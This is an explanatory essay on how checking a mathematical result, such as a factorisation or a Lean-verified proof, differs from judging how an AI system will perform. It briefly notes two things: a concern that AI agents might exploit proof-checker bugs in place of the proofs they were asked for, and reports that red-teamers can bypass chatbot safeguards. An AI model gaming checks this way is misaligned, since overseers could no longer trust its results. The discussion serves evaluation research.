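# Checking answers and judging performance: why evaluating an AI system differs from verifying a mathematical result

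## What is the difference between checking an answer and judging a performance?

Verifying a mathematical result means establishing that it meets an exact standard, such as that the two sides of an equation are equal or that each step of a proof follows from the steps before it. Evaluating an AI system (a model together with the tools, instructions and settings people use with it) means judging how well it will do the work people want it to do. People call both activities testing, and both often produce a number, but they rest on different sorts of standard and support different sorts of conclusion. These differences predate AI, and most of them can be seen in arithmetic, school essays and driving tests.

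Suppose someone claims that 8,051 = 83 × 97. A checker multiplies 83 by 97 and compares the product with 8,051, which takes less than a minute on paper. If two honest checkers get different products, at least one of them has made a mistake, and they can find it by redoing the multiplication.

A teacher marking a student's essay on the causes of the First World War has no set procedure for working out the right mark. She reads the essay, perhaps twice, weighs the argument, evidence and prose against her idea of good work at that level, and gives it 64 out of 100. This takes her a quarter of an hour. A colleague who reads just as carefully may give it 70. A second reading might not bring them together, because they differ in how much credit they give for an original argument, and neither has miscounted anything.

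In a driving test, an examiner watches the candidate drive for about half an hour and notes faults. Some faults leave little room for dispute, such as driving through a red light. Others call for judgement, such as whether the candidate waited too long at a junction or was reasonably cautious because a lorry was coming. Two examiners in the same car could disagree about that, and they cannot rerun the drive to settle it because the traffic has moved on. The test also matters mainly for what it shows about how the candidate will drive later, at night and in the rain, with no examiner in the car.

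Some terms from computer science and educational testing are useful here. A *verifier* is a procedure, person or program that decides whether an output meets a stated standard, such as the multiplication above. The standard may be an *answer key*, also called ground truth, which is the correct result that the verifier compares with the output. Or it may be a *specification*, which states exactly what an output or a whole system must satisfy. The factorisation needs only a specification ("two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051"), so a verifier can confirm the answer without knowing it beforehand.

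*Reliability* is how far a score would stay the same with a different judge, occasion or set of test items. The handbook chapter *Reliability in Educational Measurement* (2026) links the term to consistency across repeated measurements, and treats the score as an observable proxy for a skill that nobody can observe directly. *Validity* is how far the evidence supports a conclusion drawn from a score. It is a property of the conclusion rather than the test, so the same score can support one conclusion well and another badly. A good mark in school algebra is decent evidence that a pupil has mastered the course, but weaker evidence that she will cope with an engineering degree.

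A score can be reliable and still give the tester very little information. If teachers marked essays by counting words, they would agree on every score, but the scores would be poor evidence of how well the students argue. A carefully marked driving test can have the same problem. If the route never leaves quiet streets, examiners may agree on every candidate and still learn almost nothing about how any of them will join a motorway.

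### What a check costs compared with the work itself

Checking the factorisation is also much cheaper than finding it. Someone who has only the number 8,051 could try the primes in order, 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on, and would reach 83 at the twenty-third division. The check takes one multiplication. (If the claim is also that 83 and 97 are prime, a few divisions settle that too: neither is divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7, and any composite number below 121 is divisible by one of those.)

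The gap becomes enormous with larger numbers. In September 2026 Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, posted a 130-digit number online that he said divides RSA-260, a 260-digit number from a list of factoring challenges that the company RSA published in 1991. Hall, in *What’s the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?*, wrote that the search may have taken seven months. Lu explained almost nothing about his method beyond a remark about pencil and paper, which Hall thought dubious and perhaps a joke. Anyone could check the answer without knowing the method, by dividing RSA-260 by Lu's number and seeing that nothing was left over. Sixteen days later, an Anthropic researcher broke the record by using the company's model Claude and idle graphics processors to factor a larger number from the list, as Ivezic (2026) reported in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After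 RSA-260*.

The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, sets cases like this beside others where the saving shrinks or disappears. Sudoku is on the cheap side. The solver has to try many candidates against the constraints, while a checker only looks over the 27 rows, columns and boxes of the finished grid. Adding two 900-digit numbers is different, since confirming the sum takes about as much work as doing it. (The schoolroom trick of casting out nines, which compares sums of digits, catches many slips but lets two swapped digits through.)

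*LLM’s Verification Problem* (2026) adds two examples from office work. To be sure that a translation is right, someone has to, in effect, translate the passage again. And if a model has extracted one figure from each of a million PDF files, confirming a figure means opening its file and finding the table. The claim about translation is perhaps too strong, because a bilingual reader can spot an obvious mistake much faster than she could translate the page. But to certify that no errors remain, she has to check it sentence by sentence.

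Some things take more work to check than to produce. Wei's example is a fluent essay full of factual claims. A writer can assert in half a line that a treaty was unpopular or that a minister drank, and a fact-checker may need an afternoon in a library to find out whether it's true. A new diet takes even longer to check. Anyone can recommend eating only bison and broccoli, but it would take years to learn whether that does a population any good. Lu's 130 digits contain the evidence needed to check them, whereas someone checking the claim about the minister has to find evidence elsewhere.

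Preparation can make an answer faster to check. Wei points out that anybody with an answer key can mark the final answer to a competition problem in seconds, and a good set of test cases allows a quick check of code that would be tedious to read. Somebody still has to solve the competition problem first, but graders can then mark a thousand scripts quickly. Preparation doesn't always make a check conclusive. For the request "name a Dutch soccer player", a list of famous ones helps, but a name missing from the list may still be right. Wei also argues that AI learns fastest where checks are easy, which he calls the verifier's law.

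### Certificates and the class NP

Computer scientists have defined precisely what makes an answer easy to check. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *P vs NP* gives an example about student housing. Four hundred students want a hundred dormitory places, and the dean has supplied a list of pairs who must not both get in. A clerk can check a proposed hundred by looking for forbidden pairs among them. A hundred people form 4,950 pairs, so this takes an afternoon at most. Finding an acceptable hundred by trying every combination is impossible in practice, because the number of combinations has 97 digits and exceeds the number of atoms in the known universe.

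The proposed hundred is a *certificate*, a piece of evidence that makes a "yes" quick to confirm once somebody supplies it. Stephen Cook, who formulated the underlying problem in 1971 independently of Leonid Levin, uses this idea to define the class NP in *The P versus NP Problem*. A yes-or-no question belongs to NP if, whenever the answer is yes, there is short evidence for it that is quick to check. More precisely, there must be a checking procedure R and a fixed number k such that, for every instance w, the answer is yes exactly when some certificate y passes the check R(w, y) and is no longer than |w|^k, where |w| is the length of w. R must run in polynomial time, which means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of its input. For the question "is 8,051 composite?", 83 is a certificate because it lies between 1 and 8,051 and divides 8,051.

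The class P contains the questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time without a certificate. Whether P and NP are the same class was still an open question at the end of November 2026 (Basu and Sabin, 2026, *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*), though most computer scientists believe that they differ and that some problems are harder to solve than to check. Until someone proves this, our only evidence that a particular search is hard is experience. For example, nobody has published a polynomial-time method for factoring on ordinary computers or proved that none exists. Such evidence should be treated with some caution, because US security agencies announced on 2 December 2026 that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in use, though the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

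The definition of NP guarantees short evidence for a yes, but not for a no. If no acceptable group of a hundred students exists, the clerk has no obvious slip of paper to show the dean. Sometimes a no does have short evidence. For example, the complete factorisation of 8,051, 83 × 97, shows that it has no divisor between 1 and 80. For the hardest problems in NP, however, Cook reports that theorists expect no short evidence of a no in general. People who want to know that a program contains no error, or that a driver will never do anything dangerous, want evidence more like the clerk's missing slip than like Lu's 130 digits, because no single success can prove such a claim, although one bad failure would disprove it.

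A program can quickly recognise a correct *formal proof*, which is written in a language such as Lean so that every step can be checked mechanically. A practical method for solving NP problems would therefore find a proof of any theorem that has one of reasonable length. Cook thinks such a method could similarly design aeroplane wings, create physical theories and even compose music, but only to the extent that someone can find an efficient algorithm for recognising a good result. Long multiplication is such an algorithm for the factorisation, but nobody has written down an algorithm that musicians would accept for judging a string quartet.

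### The standard and the object

The factorisation and the driving test differ in two respects that people often treat as one. The first is the standard, which may be fixed, so that everyone who applies it correctly gets the same result, or may require judgement. The second is the object under test, which may be a single finished output or the future conduct of whoever or whatever produced it. The two vary independently, so there are four combinations.

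| | One finished output | Future conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed standard | A proof: does every step follow? | A calculator's accuracy: will it add correctly whatever the user keys in? |
| Matter of judgement | An essay: how good is it? | A doctor's competence: will she treat her patients well? |

Every sum a calculator displays is either right or wrong, whatever anyone's opinion, but judging the calculator still requires a prediction because nobody can check every sum. An eight-digit calculator accepts roughly 10^16 pairs of numbers for addition alone, and testing a million pairs a second would take more than three hundred years. So the buyer infers, from a sample or from knowledge of the circuits, that the untested sums will also be right.

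The essay presents the opposite difficulty. Both teachers have read all of it, but they disagree about how good it is. Judging a doctor's competence involves both problems, because good treatment is partly a matter of professional judgement and the people who license her want to know how she will treat patients she has not yet met. The driving test belongs beside the doctor's competence in the table.

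It is easy to confuse checking an answer with judging a performance. Wei lists a website like Instagram among his easy checks, because a team needs years to write the code but any layperson can quickly verify that the site is working properly. The layperson can verify only that it works on her own phone at that moment. Her check is weak evidence about the site's conduct, such as whether it will stay up when millions of people log in at once or keep their passwords safe.

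Questions about AI can fall anywhere in the table. A proof written by a model is a finished output that can be checked against a fixed standard. Whether the model is fit to advise patients depends on how it will behave in future, and the standard for that is largely a matter of judgement. Most evaluation of AI systems belongs in the right-hand column, because whoever deploys a system will use it on work that does not exist yet.

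A verdict can depend on judgement without being arbitrary, though people dismiss judged marks as "just subjective" when comparing them with proofs. The teachers who gave 64 and 70 would both have failed a page of unconnected sentences, and each can point to passages that support her mark. Teachers can also make mistakes that their colleagues can identify, such as taking off marks for untidy handwriting when the task was to assess the argument. Researchers measure how closely competent judges agree.

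Most real tasks involve both checking and judging. A reader can check an essay's length, dates and quotations, but must also weigh its argument. A driving examiner can read the speed off the dial but has to judge whether it was too fast for the fog. A program may confirm every step of a proof, but mathematicians still have to judge whether the theorem was worth proving, or whether they can learn anything from the proof. Cook foresaw that formal proofs found by computer might at first be unintelligible to human readers, and that finding intelligible ones would then require an algorithm that could recognise them.

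## What exactly is checked when a mathematical proof is verified?

Mathematicians leave most of the steps out of a written proof. The author writes "by symmetry" or "a standard argument gives", and a referee who knows the field fills the gap or asks for more. A formal proof includes every step. People could in theory check one by hand, as Hales (2026) notes in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, but it has so many steps that they use a program called a *proof assistant* to check it. Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013 while at Microsoft, is the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians. Its users maintain a common library, Mathlib, with nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions that anyone can build on.

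A theorem in Lean works like a function. For example, the theorem that the square of an even number is even takes a number and a proof that the number is even, and returns a proof that its square is even. To prove that 6² is even, someone supplies the number 6 and a proof that 6 is even. A small program at the centre of Lean, the *kernel*, then checks that the second input proves that 6 is even (a proof that 8 is even won't do) and that the result proves the statement the author set out to prove. A long proof consists of an enormous number of these applications, nested inside one another, and the kernel checks them all.

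A proof ultimately rests on definitions and axioms. Lean has three standard axioms. One is a form of the axiom of choice, another lets two statements count as equal if each implies the other, and the third lets mathematicians treat related objects as one, as they do with the fractions 1/2 and 2/4. Anyone can use Lean to list the axioms a theorem depends on. The list also reveals unfinished proofs, because writing "sorry" in place of a missing step in effect assumes that step, and the assumption appears in the list.

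Hardly anyone writes the individual steps of a formal proof. People write short commands, and a part of Lean called the elaborator expands them into the full proof. The elaborator may contain errors, and de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, calls it untrusted by design, so the kernel has to reject any bad step on its own. It also doesn't matter whether the commands came from a professor, a student guessing, or a language model, because the kernel examines only the proof, which is a certificate in the sense of the previous section. This has become important as proofs have grown. According to Hales, people spent about 20 work-years on the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about packing spheres, which has some 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had written in 11 days.

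### Buzzard's four questions

The kernel establishes that a particular formal statement follows from particular axioms. People who hear that a proof "is checked in Lean" usually infer that a theorem they know by name is true, which requires more steps. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, broke that inference into four questions in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), dated 12 November. He was responding to OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics papers on 6 October. The company's models took about three hours per paper on average, according to Benjamin Friedman's *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). Lean code accompanied 290 of the theorems.

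Buzzard first asks whether the formal statement matches the informal one. By Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Buzzard gives a two-line Lean version in which aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3. This version is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still compiles it because a statement only needs to be well formed to compile.

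That slip would do little harm, because nobody could prove the result. A slip that makes a theorem easier to prove is more dangerous. Suppose the author had required a, b and c to be positive but had also mistakenly required their product to be 0. No numbers meet both conditions, so the theorem would have no counterexamples and would therefore be true. The kernel would correctly accept a very short proof of it.

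A competent reader can spot the zero in two lines, but some statements are much longer. Buzzard describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that rests on more than 10,000 lines of definitions that Mathlib lacks. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. To know what Axiom proved, a reader would have to read about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library that AI wrote, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the exceptional groups on the list. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. This argument is reasonable for omissions, because if a definition had accidentally excluded a real group, the claim that the list is complete would be false and no proof would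 exist. But a proof of completeness is no evidence against accidental extra entries, because they would leave the list complete.

Sometimes the formal statement is a different theorem. By Buzzard's count, the Lean code for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems (13%) does not state the main theorem of the paper. One of these papers settles Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had described the files only as Lean code that went with the papers, and Buzzard's impression is that it published before some of the formalisations were complete. But a reader who saw a Lean file attached to a paper could easily have concluded that the paper's main theorem had been formally verified.

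His next question is whether the code compiles, which can be hard to check. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13 million lines of code on Fermat's Last Theorem, he put them in a sandbox, an isolated part of his computer, because code from an unknown source might delete his files. He quickly ran out of memory and told the company he could make no claims about the work until he had seen it compile. Anthropic then lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the code compiled on it.

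Code can compile and still not prove what it appears to prove. Lean users can introduce their own definitions and notation, so a familiar name may have a new meaning somewhere in a library of thousands of files. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Buzzard recommends a tool called Comparator to address this problem. Someone writes a short "challenge" file that gives the statement without a proof and uses only trusted definitions. Comparator then checks that the theorem in the "solution" is exactly that statement. Its documentation on Reservoir, Lean's package index, lists the assumptions behind this guarantee, including that the solution can't break out of the sandbox and that the kernel is correct.

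The correctness of the kernel is the subject of Buzzard's last question, and in July 2026 the answer had turned out to be no.

### The soundness bug of July 2026

On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that he had produced with help from AI. Collatz guessed that if you repeatedly halve even numbers and replace each odd number N by 3N + 1, every starting number eventually leads to 1. Nobody had found an exception. Lean's kernel accepted Kumar's proof that one exists, and so did nanoda, a separate kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in another programming language to provide a second check.

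The proof exploited a mistake in how the kernel handles definitions such as "a tree is a node with a list of smaller trees", where the new kind of object appears inside an existing one. The kernel translates these definitions into a simpler form. If a definition had a parameter that it never used, the translation removed it and the kernel never checked it, so an author could supply nonsense for that parameter and derive a contradiction. Anything follows from a contradiction, so Kumar could as easily have "proved" the Riemann hypothesis or that 1 = 2.

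Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a plain contradiction and reported it. The developers pushed a fix within an hour. De Moura traces nanoda's failure to a different bug, which its maintainers had fixed a week before Gopinathan's report, but the copy that accepted Kumar's proof was a week old. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the model had seen the report of nanoda's bug. Some users proposed blocking the route that had let the bad definition reach the kernel without passing through the elaborator. De Moura refused on principle, because an attacker could always write the compiled files directly, and a kernel should not need protection from its input.

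Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, drew a harsher lesson in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026). He admits that Isabelle has had such bugs too, but objects that Lean's kernel does too much. Other proof assistants assume a few principles and build everything else from them, so that an error in the elaborate parts cannot produce a contradiction. Paulson also wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that the main kernel missed. Such cases emerged within two days, when de Moura reported that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, using an AI specialised in cybersecurity, had helped to find several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught every one. These came from a deliberate search rather than from anyone's false theorem, but they show that a second kernel is worth running. Paulson's point about complexity is harder to answer,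 and Lean's developers have since begun work on simpler kernels.

De Moura (2026) announced in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that by October Lean came with four additional kernels. One of them, con-leche, has a formal proof of its own correctness, which Claude wrote under the supervision of Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer. The proof interprets Lean's logic within a version of set theory and shows that con-leche's checking method cannot accept a contradiction as long as that version is consistent. It doesn't cover the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program, so Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same method. A compiler error would now go undetected only if it affected two unrelated compilers in the same way.

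People had also begun to worry that AI agents would look for bugs of this kind instead of writing the proofs they were asked for. Breitner (2026) says in *Riemann con leche* that he has not yet seen an agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone told it to.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The new kernels soon had a serious test. The zeta function encodes the prime numbers, and Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all its zeros have real part ½, apart from some well-understood "trivial" ones. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) describes the release as 175,187 Lean files with about 17 million lines and no comments. The only accompanying paper was a four-page note. Alpöge also had a prose draft of more than 250,000 pages, which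 he chose not to publish. He wrote that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument.

Referees checking the proof in the ordinary way would hardly have known where to begin. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities issued a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), in which they declared "full confidence" that the proof was correct and went through Buzzard's four questions one at a time.

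Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. One was Andrew Sutherland of MIT, whose log, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), records no errors in any of the 175,187 files. It also shows that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms and that the copy of Mathlib was byte-for-byte identical to the official one. To check whether the code proved the right statement, volunteers wrote a file that contained the hypothesis and imported only Mathlib. Two tools, Comparator and a similar function in con-leche, confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched the statement in that file.

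For the last question they ran several kernels on the export, which is a plain list of proof steps, so any malicious code hidden in the Lean files could not have run there. Nanoda accepted the export after 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and con-leche took just over three minutes on 64. An older version of con-leche returned no verdict because it didn't support one of the definitions. Another kernel, lean4lean, reached its step limit on five files but accepted them after Sutherland raised the limit. Lean's own kernel had accepted every file individually, but on the morning of 22 November, a day after the joint statement, Maier found that its separate run over the complete export was still going.

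On 25 November, Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a rewritten proof of the same theorems. It has about 76,000 lines, less than 1/200 the length of the original. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Comparator and all six kernels accepted it the next day after a five-hour run.

All that remained was for a person to judge whether the formal statement matched the informal one, and in this case there was little to read. *The Twenty Lines*, a page on the anonymous site Artificial Wasteland, explains all of it clause by clause. Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis is one line of that text. It is the claim that every complex number s at which the zeta function is zero has real part ½, unless s is 1 or one of the numbers −2, −4, −6 and so on. These negative even numbers are the trivial zeros, and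 the statement would be false if it didn't exclude them.

Loeffler's first formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis lacked the clause about 1. The zeta function diverges at 1, but every function in Lean must have a value everywhere. The definition that Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* involves dividing by 1 − s, and Lean's convention is that 1/0 = 0, so the function gets an arbitrary value at 1, about −0.977. Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg noticed that if this value had been 0, Lean's zeta function would have had a zero with real part 1, and the formal hypothesis would have been false even if the real one is true. The value happens not to be 0, so the first version was sound.

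Alpöge's release also proves the hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that govern, for instance, how many primes end in 7. Those statements were new with the release, so readers had not had years to check them. One of them uses a strict inequality to cover only points with real part greater than 0. With "at least 0" instead, the statement would have been false, because some of these functions have infinitely many zeros with real part 0.

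On the same day as Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page proof of the generalised hypothesis, written without AI. The mathematician Brian Conrad had been reading the proof for months. Torres reports that about eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had written to him about problems they had found in it with the help of AI models.

### A checked theorem and an unchecked argument

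Many AI-written papers now come with a Lean translation of their proofs. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue that a written proof can be wrong even if its translation passes. Their first example, from school algebra, is the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave a chatbot a wrong proof, which factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for that argument in Lean. (At x = 0 this factorisation gives −1, while the original expression gives 1.) The chatbot returned a valid Lean proof, but it used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so its validity did not show that the submitted proof was correct.

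In September 2026 OpenAI proved that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. It published a paper and a Lean proof, which differ in places. Lemma 8.6 of the paper bounds the derivatives of one function in terms of those of another, and needs four extra derivatives. The closest theorem in the Lean code needs five, so it is weaker. A later bound, on the effect of pressure, differs more. The Lean version includes a quantity that doesn't appear in the paper's version, and is proved by a different argument.

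Bastounis and his colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, and they do not claim that the written proof is wrong. The code therefore settles whether solutions can blow up, but a mathematician who wants to use Lemma 8.6 as written has to check its written proof, because the kernel has checked only the version with five derivatives. Bastounis and his colleagues also argue that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve. That result concerns every possible text, so it should not discourage anyone from checking a particular one. They found the discrepancy in Lemma 8.6 by comparing the two versions themselves, with some help from a chatbot.

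Alpöge's proof avoids the problem by having no written version that anyone could mistake for the checked one.

### Understanding, importance and elegance

People knew that the Riemann hypothesis was true before anyone could explain why. Maier wrote two days after the release that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the whole proof. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at Waterloo, has been writing a guide to the proof with help from several AI models. By 22 November his draft had 265 pages and reduced the hypothesis to thirteen simpler claims, none of which it fully proved.

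Well before this, Peter Scholze, a winner of the Fields Medal, admitted to "small lingering doubts" about a proof of his own. A team under Johan Commelin verified it in Lean with only minor corrections and without fully understanding it, according to a 2026 presentation on Lean's website. Scholze said that Lean had helped them find their way through a thick jungle. The check gave him the certainty he lacked, but most readers of a proof want to learn something from it that they can use elsewhere.

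Friedman believes theorems verified in Lean, but he calls this basically an appeal to authority and says he doesn't *know* such a theorem is true until he has studied it and convinced himself. He is partly right, but Lean differs from an authority such as a famous professor because someone who doubts its kernel can run a different kernel or write one. His argument works better as a description of what a mathematician loses by never working through the proof.

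The kernel also does not check whether a theorem matters. It would return the same verdict for a valid proof of 2 + 2 = 4 as for one of the Riemann hypothesis, and it treats Lech's conjecture no differently from Corollary 5.4, an intermediate result used to reach it. Sernau's 76,000 lines and Alpöge's 17 million also get the same verdict, although any mathematician would prefer Sernau's. Experts decide such things by discussion, and they may disagree for years while agreeing completely that the proof is valid.

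### Why the check is so strong

Within its limits, this is about as strong as checking gets. In the Riemann case, part of that strength came from the statement being public and fixed before the proof existed. Loeffler and Stoll published their account of it in July 2025, sixteen months before Alpöge's release, and specialists had already argued over its clauses, so nobody could adjust it afterwards to suit what Claude had managed to prove. A small qualification is that the original proof and Sernau's shorter one use different versions of Mathlib. The line that states the hypothesis reads the same in both, but some of the definitions underneath it have changed. Artificial Wasteland notes that Sutherland acknowledged he had not formally checked that the two are equivalent.

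The certificate is also complete, because the exported proof, a file of about 62 gigabytes, contains everything that bears on whether the theorem follows from the axioms. A sceptic with a large enough computer can download the file from Sutherland's page and run con-leche, which checks every step in under four minutes. She doesn't need Alpöge's cooperation, a laboratory or a sample of cases.

Finally, a valid proof stays valid for whoever uses the theorem next, although the software around it changes. *The Footprint Moved* describes how the owners of Artificial Wasteland put Buzzard's questions to 26 of their own Lean files. Six kernels accepted all the files, but two of the files no longer compiled under the newest release of Lean. Thirteen sentences on the site also claimed more than the files proved. Anyone who keeps a proof together with the version of Lean it was written for can avoid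 the compilation problem. If someone discovers another bug in a kernel, the repaired kernel can check the old proofs again because they are still complete.

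## Why does a correct answer say little about the system that gave it?

Suppose someone asks a chatbot to factorise 8,051 and it replies 83 × 97. One multiplication shows that the answer is right, but not how the chatbot arrived at it. The chatbot may have used a sound method, recalled the answer from its training data, or guessed. How well it handles the next number could depend heavily on which of these it did.

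A correct output shows only that the system handled one input correctly. Even a large sample of good outputs can't prove that the system will produce acceptable outputs for every input it meets, because it may fail on inputs that weren't tested. Testers therefore usually make the weaker claim that failures are rare, and elementary statistics gives the number of good outputs needed to support it.

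### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails on a proportion p of its inputs, and a tester runs n trials without seeing a failure. If the trials are independent, the probability of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find how large p could be before a clean run would be surprising, which by convention means a probability below 5%, the tester solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

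If a system completes n trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. A hundred clean trials give a bound of about 3%, and showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean trials. The approximation is poor when n is small, but the exact bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), is easy to compute. It is 26% after ten clean trials and 95% after one, so by this standard a single correct answer is compatible with a system that gets nineteen answers in twenty wrong.

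The 95% describes the method. If the true rate were above the bound, a clean run of that length would turn up less than one time in twenty. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below the bound, which would depend on what the tester believed beforehand. (If she began by thinking every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely, the two come out nearly the same.)

If one of the n trials fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, so the tester needs about 47,000 trials instead of 30,000 to get back to 1 in 10,000. Marking the answers can be more work than running the trials. A program can mark 30,000 factorisations in a moment, but if each trial produces an essay that takes a teacher 15 minutes to mark, the marking takes 7,500 hours, or about four years of full-time work. If the markers miss half of the failures, the bound for a run with no observed failures doubles from 3/n to 6/n,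 because the run may contain failures they missed.

Whether an error rate of 1 in 10,000 is good enough depends on the use. At that rate, a system that answers a million questions a day gives a hundred bad answers, which matters little if they are film recommendations and a lot if they are drug doses.

### Where the assumptions fail

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, the inputs are representative of those in real use, and the system stays the same throughout. These assumptions are all hard to meet when testing AI.

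Test items are often near-copies of each other. Suppose a tester makes 30,000 questions from 300 templates by changing the names and numbers. If the system handles all hundred versions of a template alike, she effectively has 300 trials, and the bound is 1% instead of 0.01%. Repeating a question doesn't help much either. Language models can answer the same question differently each time, as Manheim points out in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid*, so repetition provides information, but only about that question.

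It is also hard to choose test inputs that represent real use. Galois, a company that specialises in mathematical methods for checking software, gives the example of a model that predicts a patient's blood sugar from a glucose monitor and an insulin pump. A tester who has covered the full range of both readings may still have missed whole classes of real situations, because meals, exercise and hormones also affect those readings. In many branches of engineering, a tester can fill gaps between tests by interpolation, because a bridge that holds 10 tonnes and 12 tonnes will hold 11. Neural networks often don't behave so smoothly. Noise too faint for a person to see can make an image classifier label a dog as an ostrich, so success on one photograph is weak evidence even about a photograph that looks identical.

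Some users look for failures on purpose. If one strange phrase among trillions switches off a chatbot's safeguards, random trials will practically never include it. Once somebody posts the phrase online, anyone can use it, and the failure rate measured beforehand no longer describes how often the system fails in use. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, therefore employs people to attack them. According to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a UK government announcement, the safeguards of every system it had tested could still be bypassed. But the time its attackers needed to find a general way round a model's safety rules had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations. That time is a better measure of resistance to deliberate attack than a failure rate, though it was measured only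 with the attackers AISI employed.

Judging a system by an earlier answer also assumes that the system has stayed the same. Manheim lists the exact version of the model, the prompt and the temperature (which controls how random the wording is) among the things that can alter a result, and complains that evaluators sometimes don't report which version or tools they used. The same model can also be part of two systems. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced two products built on one model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. A test of how readily Mythos helps with a cyberattack would not reliably predict how Fable responds.

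Testers often work on an early version, too. The evaluation organisation METR (2026) published its assessment of Mythos 5.2 on the day of release, 9 November, but its observations dated from 23 September and concerned a snapshot that it calls "Model 3 Early" elsewhere. Strictly, n goes back to zero whenever the developer changes the model, the instructions or the tools. In practice people assume that a small update changes little, which is probably true most of the time, but the trials provide no evidence for it. Customers may not even know about an update. Trager (2025), in *Prioritizing Technical Governance Investments*, distinguishes verifying a system one controls from verifying one that someone else runs, where the verifier also has to worry about trust and incomplete information.

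### Proving something about every input

Alan Turing asked in 1949 how one can check a routine "in the sense of making sure that it is right". Formal methods, the field that grew out of this question, uses mathematics to reason about everything a program could do instead of sampling what it does.

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice published a proof that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has a given property. This holds for any property that depends only on what programs compute and that some programs have and others lack. Suppose, for example, that a detector could always tell whether a program prints "no". Given any program P, we could write a new program that runs P silently and then prints "no". The new program prints "no" exactly when P eventually stops, so we could use the detector to find out whether P stops. Turing had already proved that no program can decide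 this for every P.

Rice's theorem rules out a single procedure that works for all programs, but people can still prove things about a particular program, especially one they wrote with a proof in mind. The theorem isn't the main obstacle for a neural network that labels images. A single pass through such a network always stops, and the possible inputs are finite, so in principle a computer could try them all. But a small greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 shades has about 10^1888 possible values, which is far too many to try in practice.

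A short proof can cover infinitely many inputs, which nobody could test one at a time. For example, suppose a small network has one input x between 0 and 1 and two internal units that compute max(0, 2x − 1) and max(0, 1 − 2x). Its output is their sum, and we want to prove that this never exceeds 1. Each unit lies between 0 and 1, so adding the ranges shows only that the output is at most 2. But the first unit is 0 when x is at most ½, and the second is 0 when x is at least ½. At least one unit is therefore 0 for every x, and the other is at most 1, so the output is at most 1.

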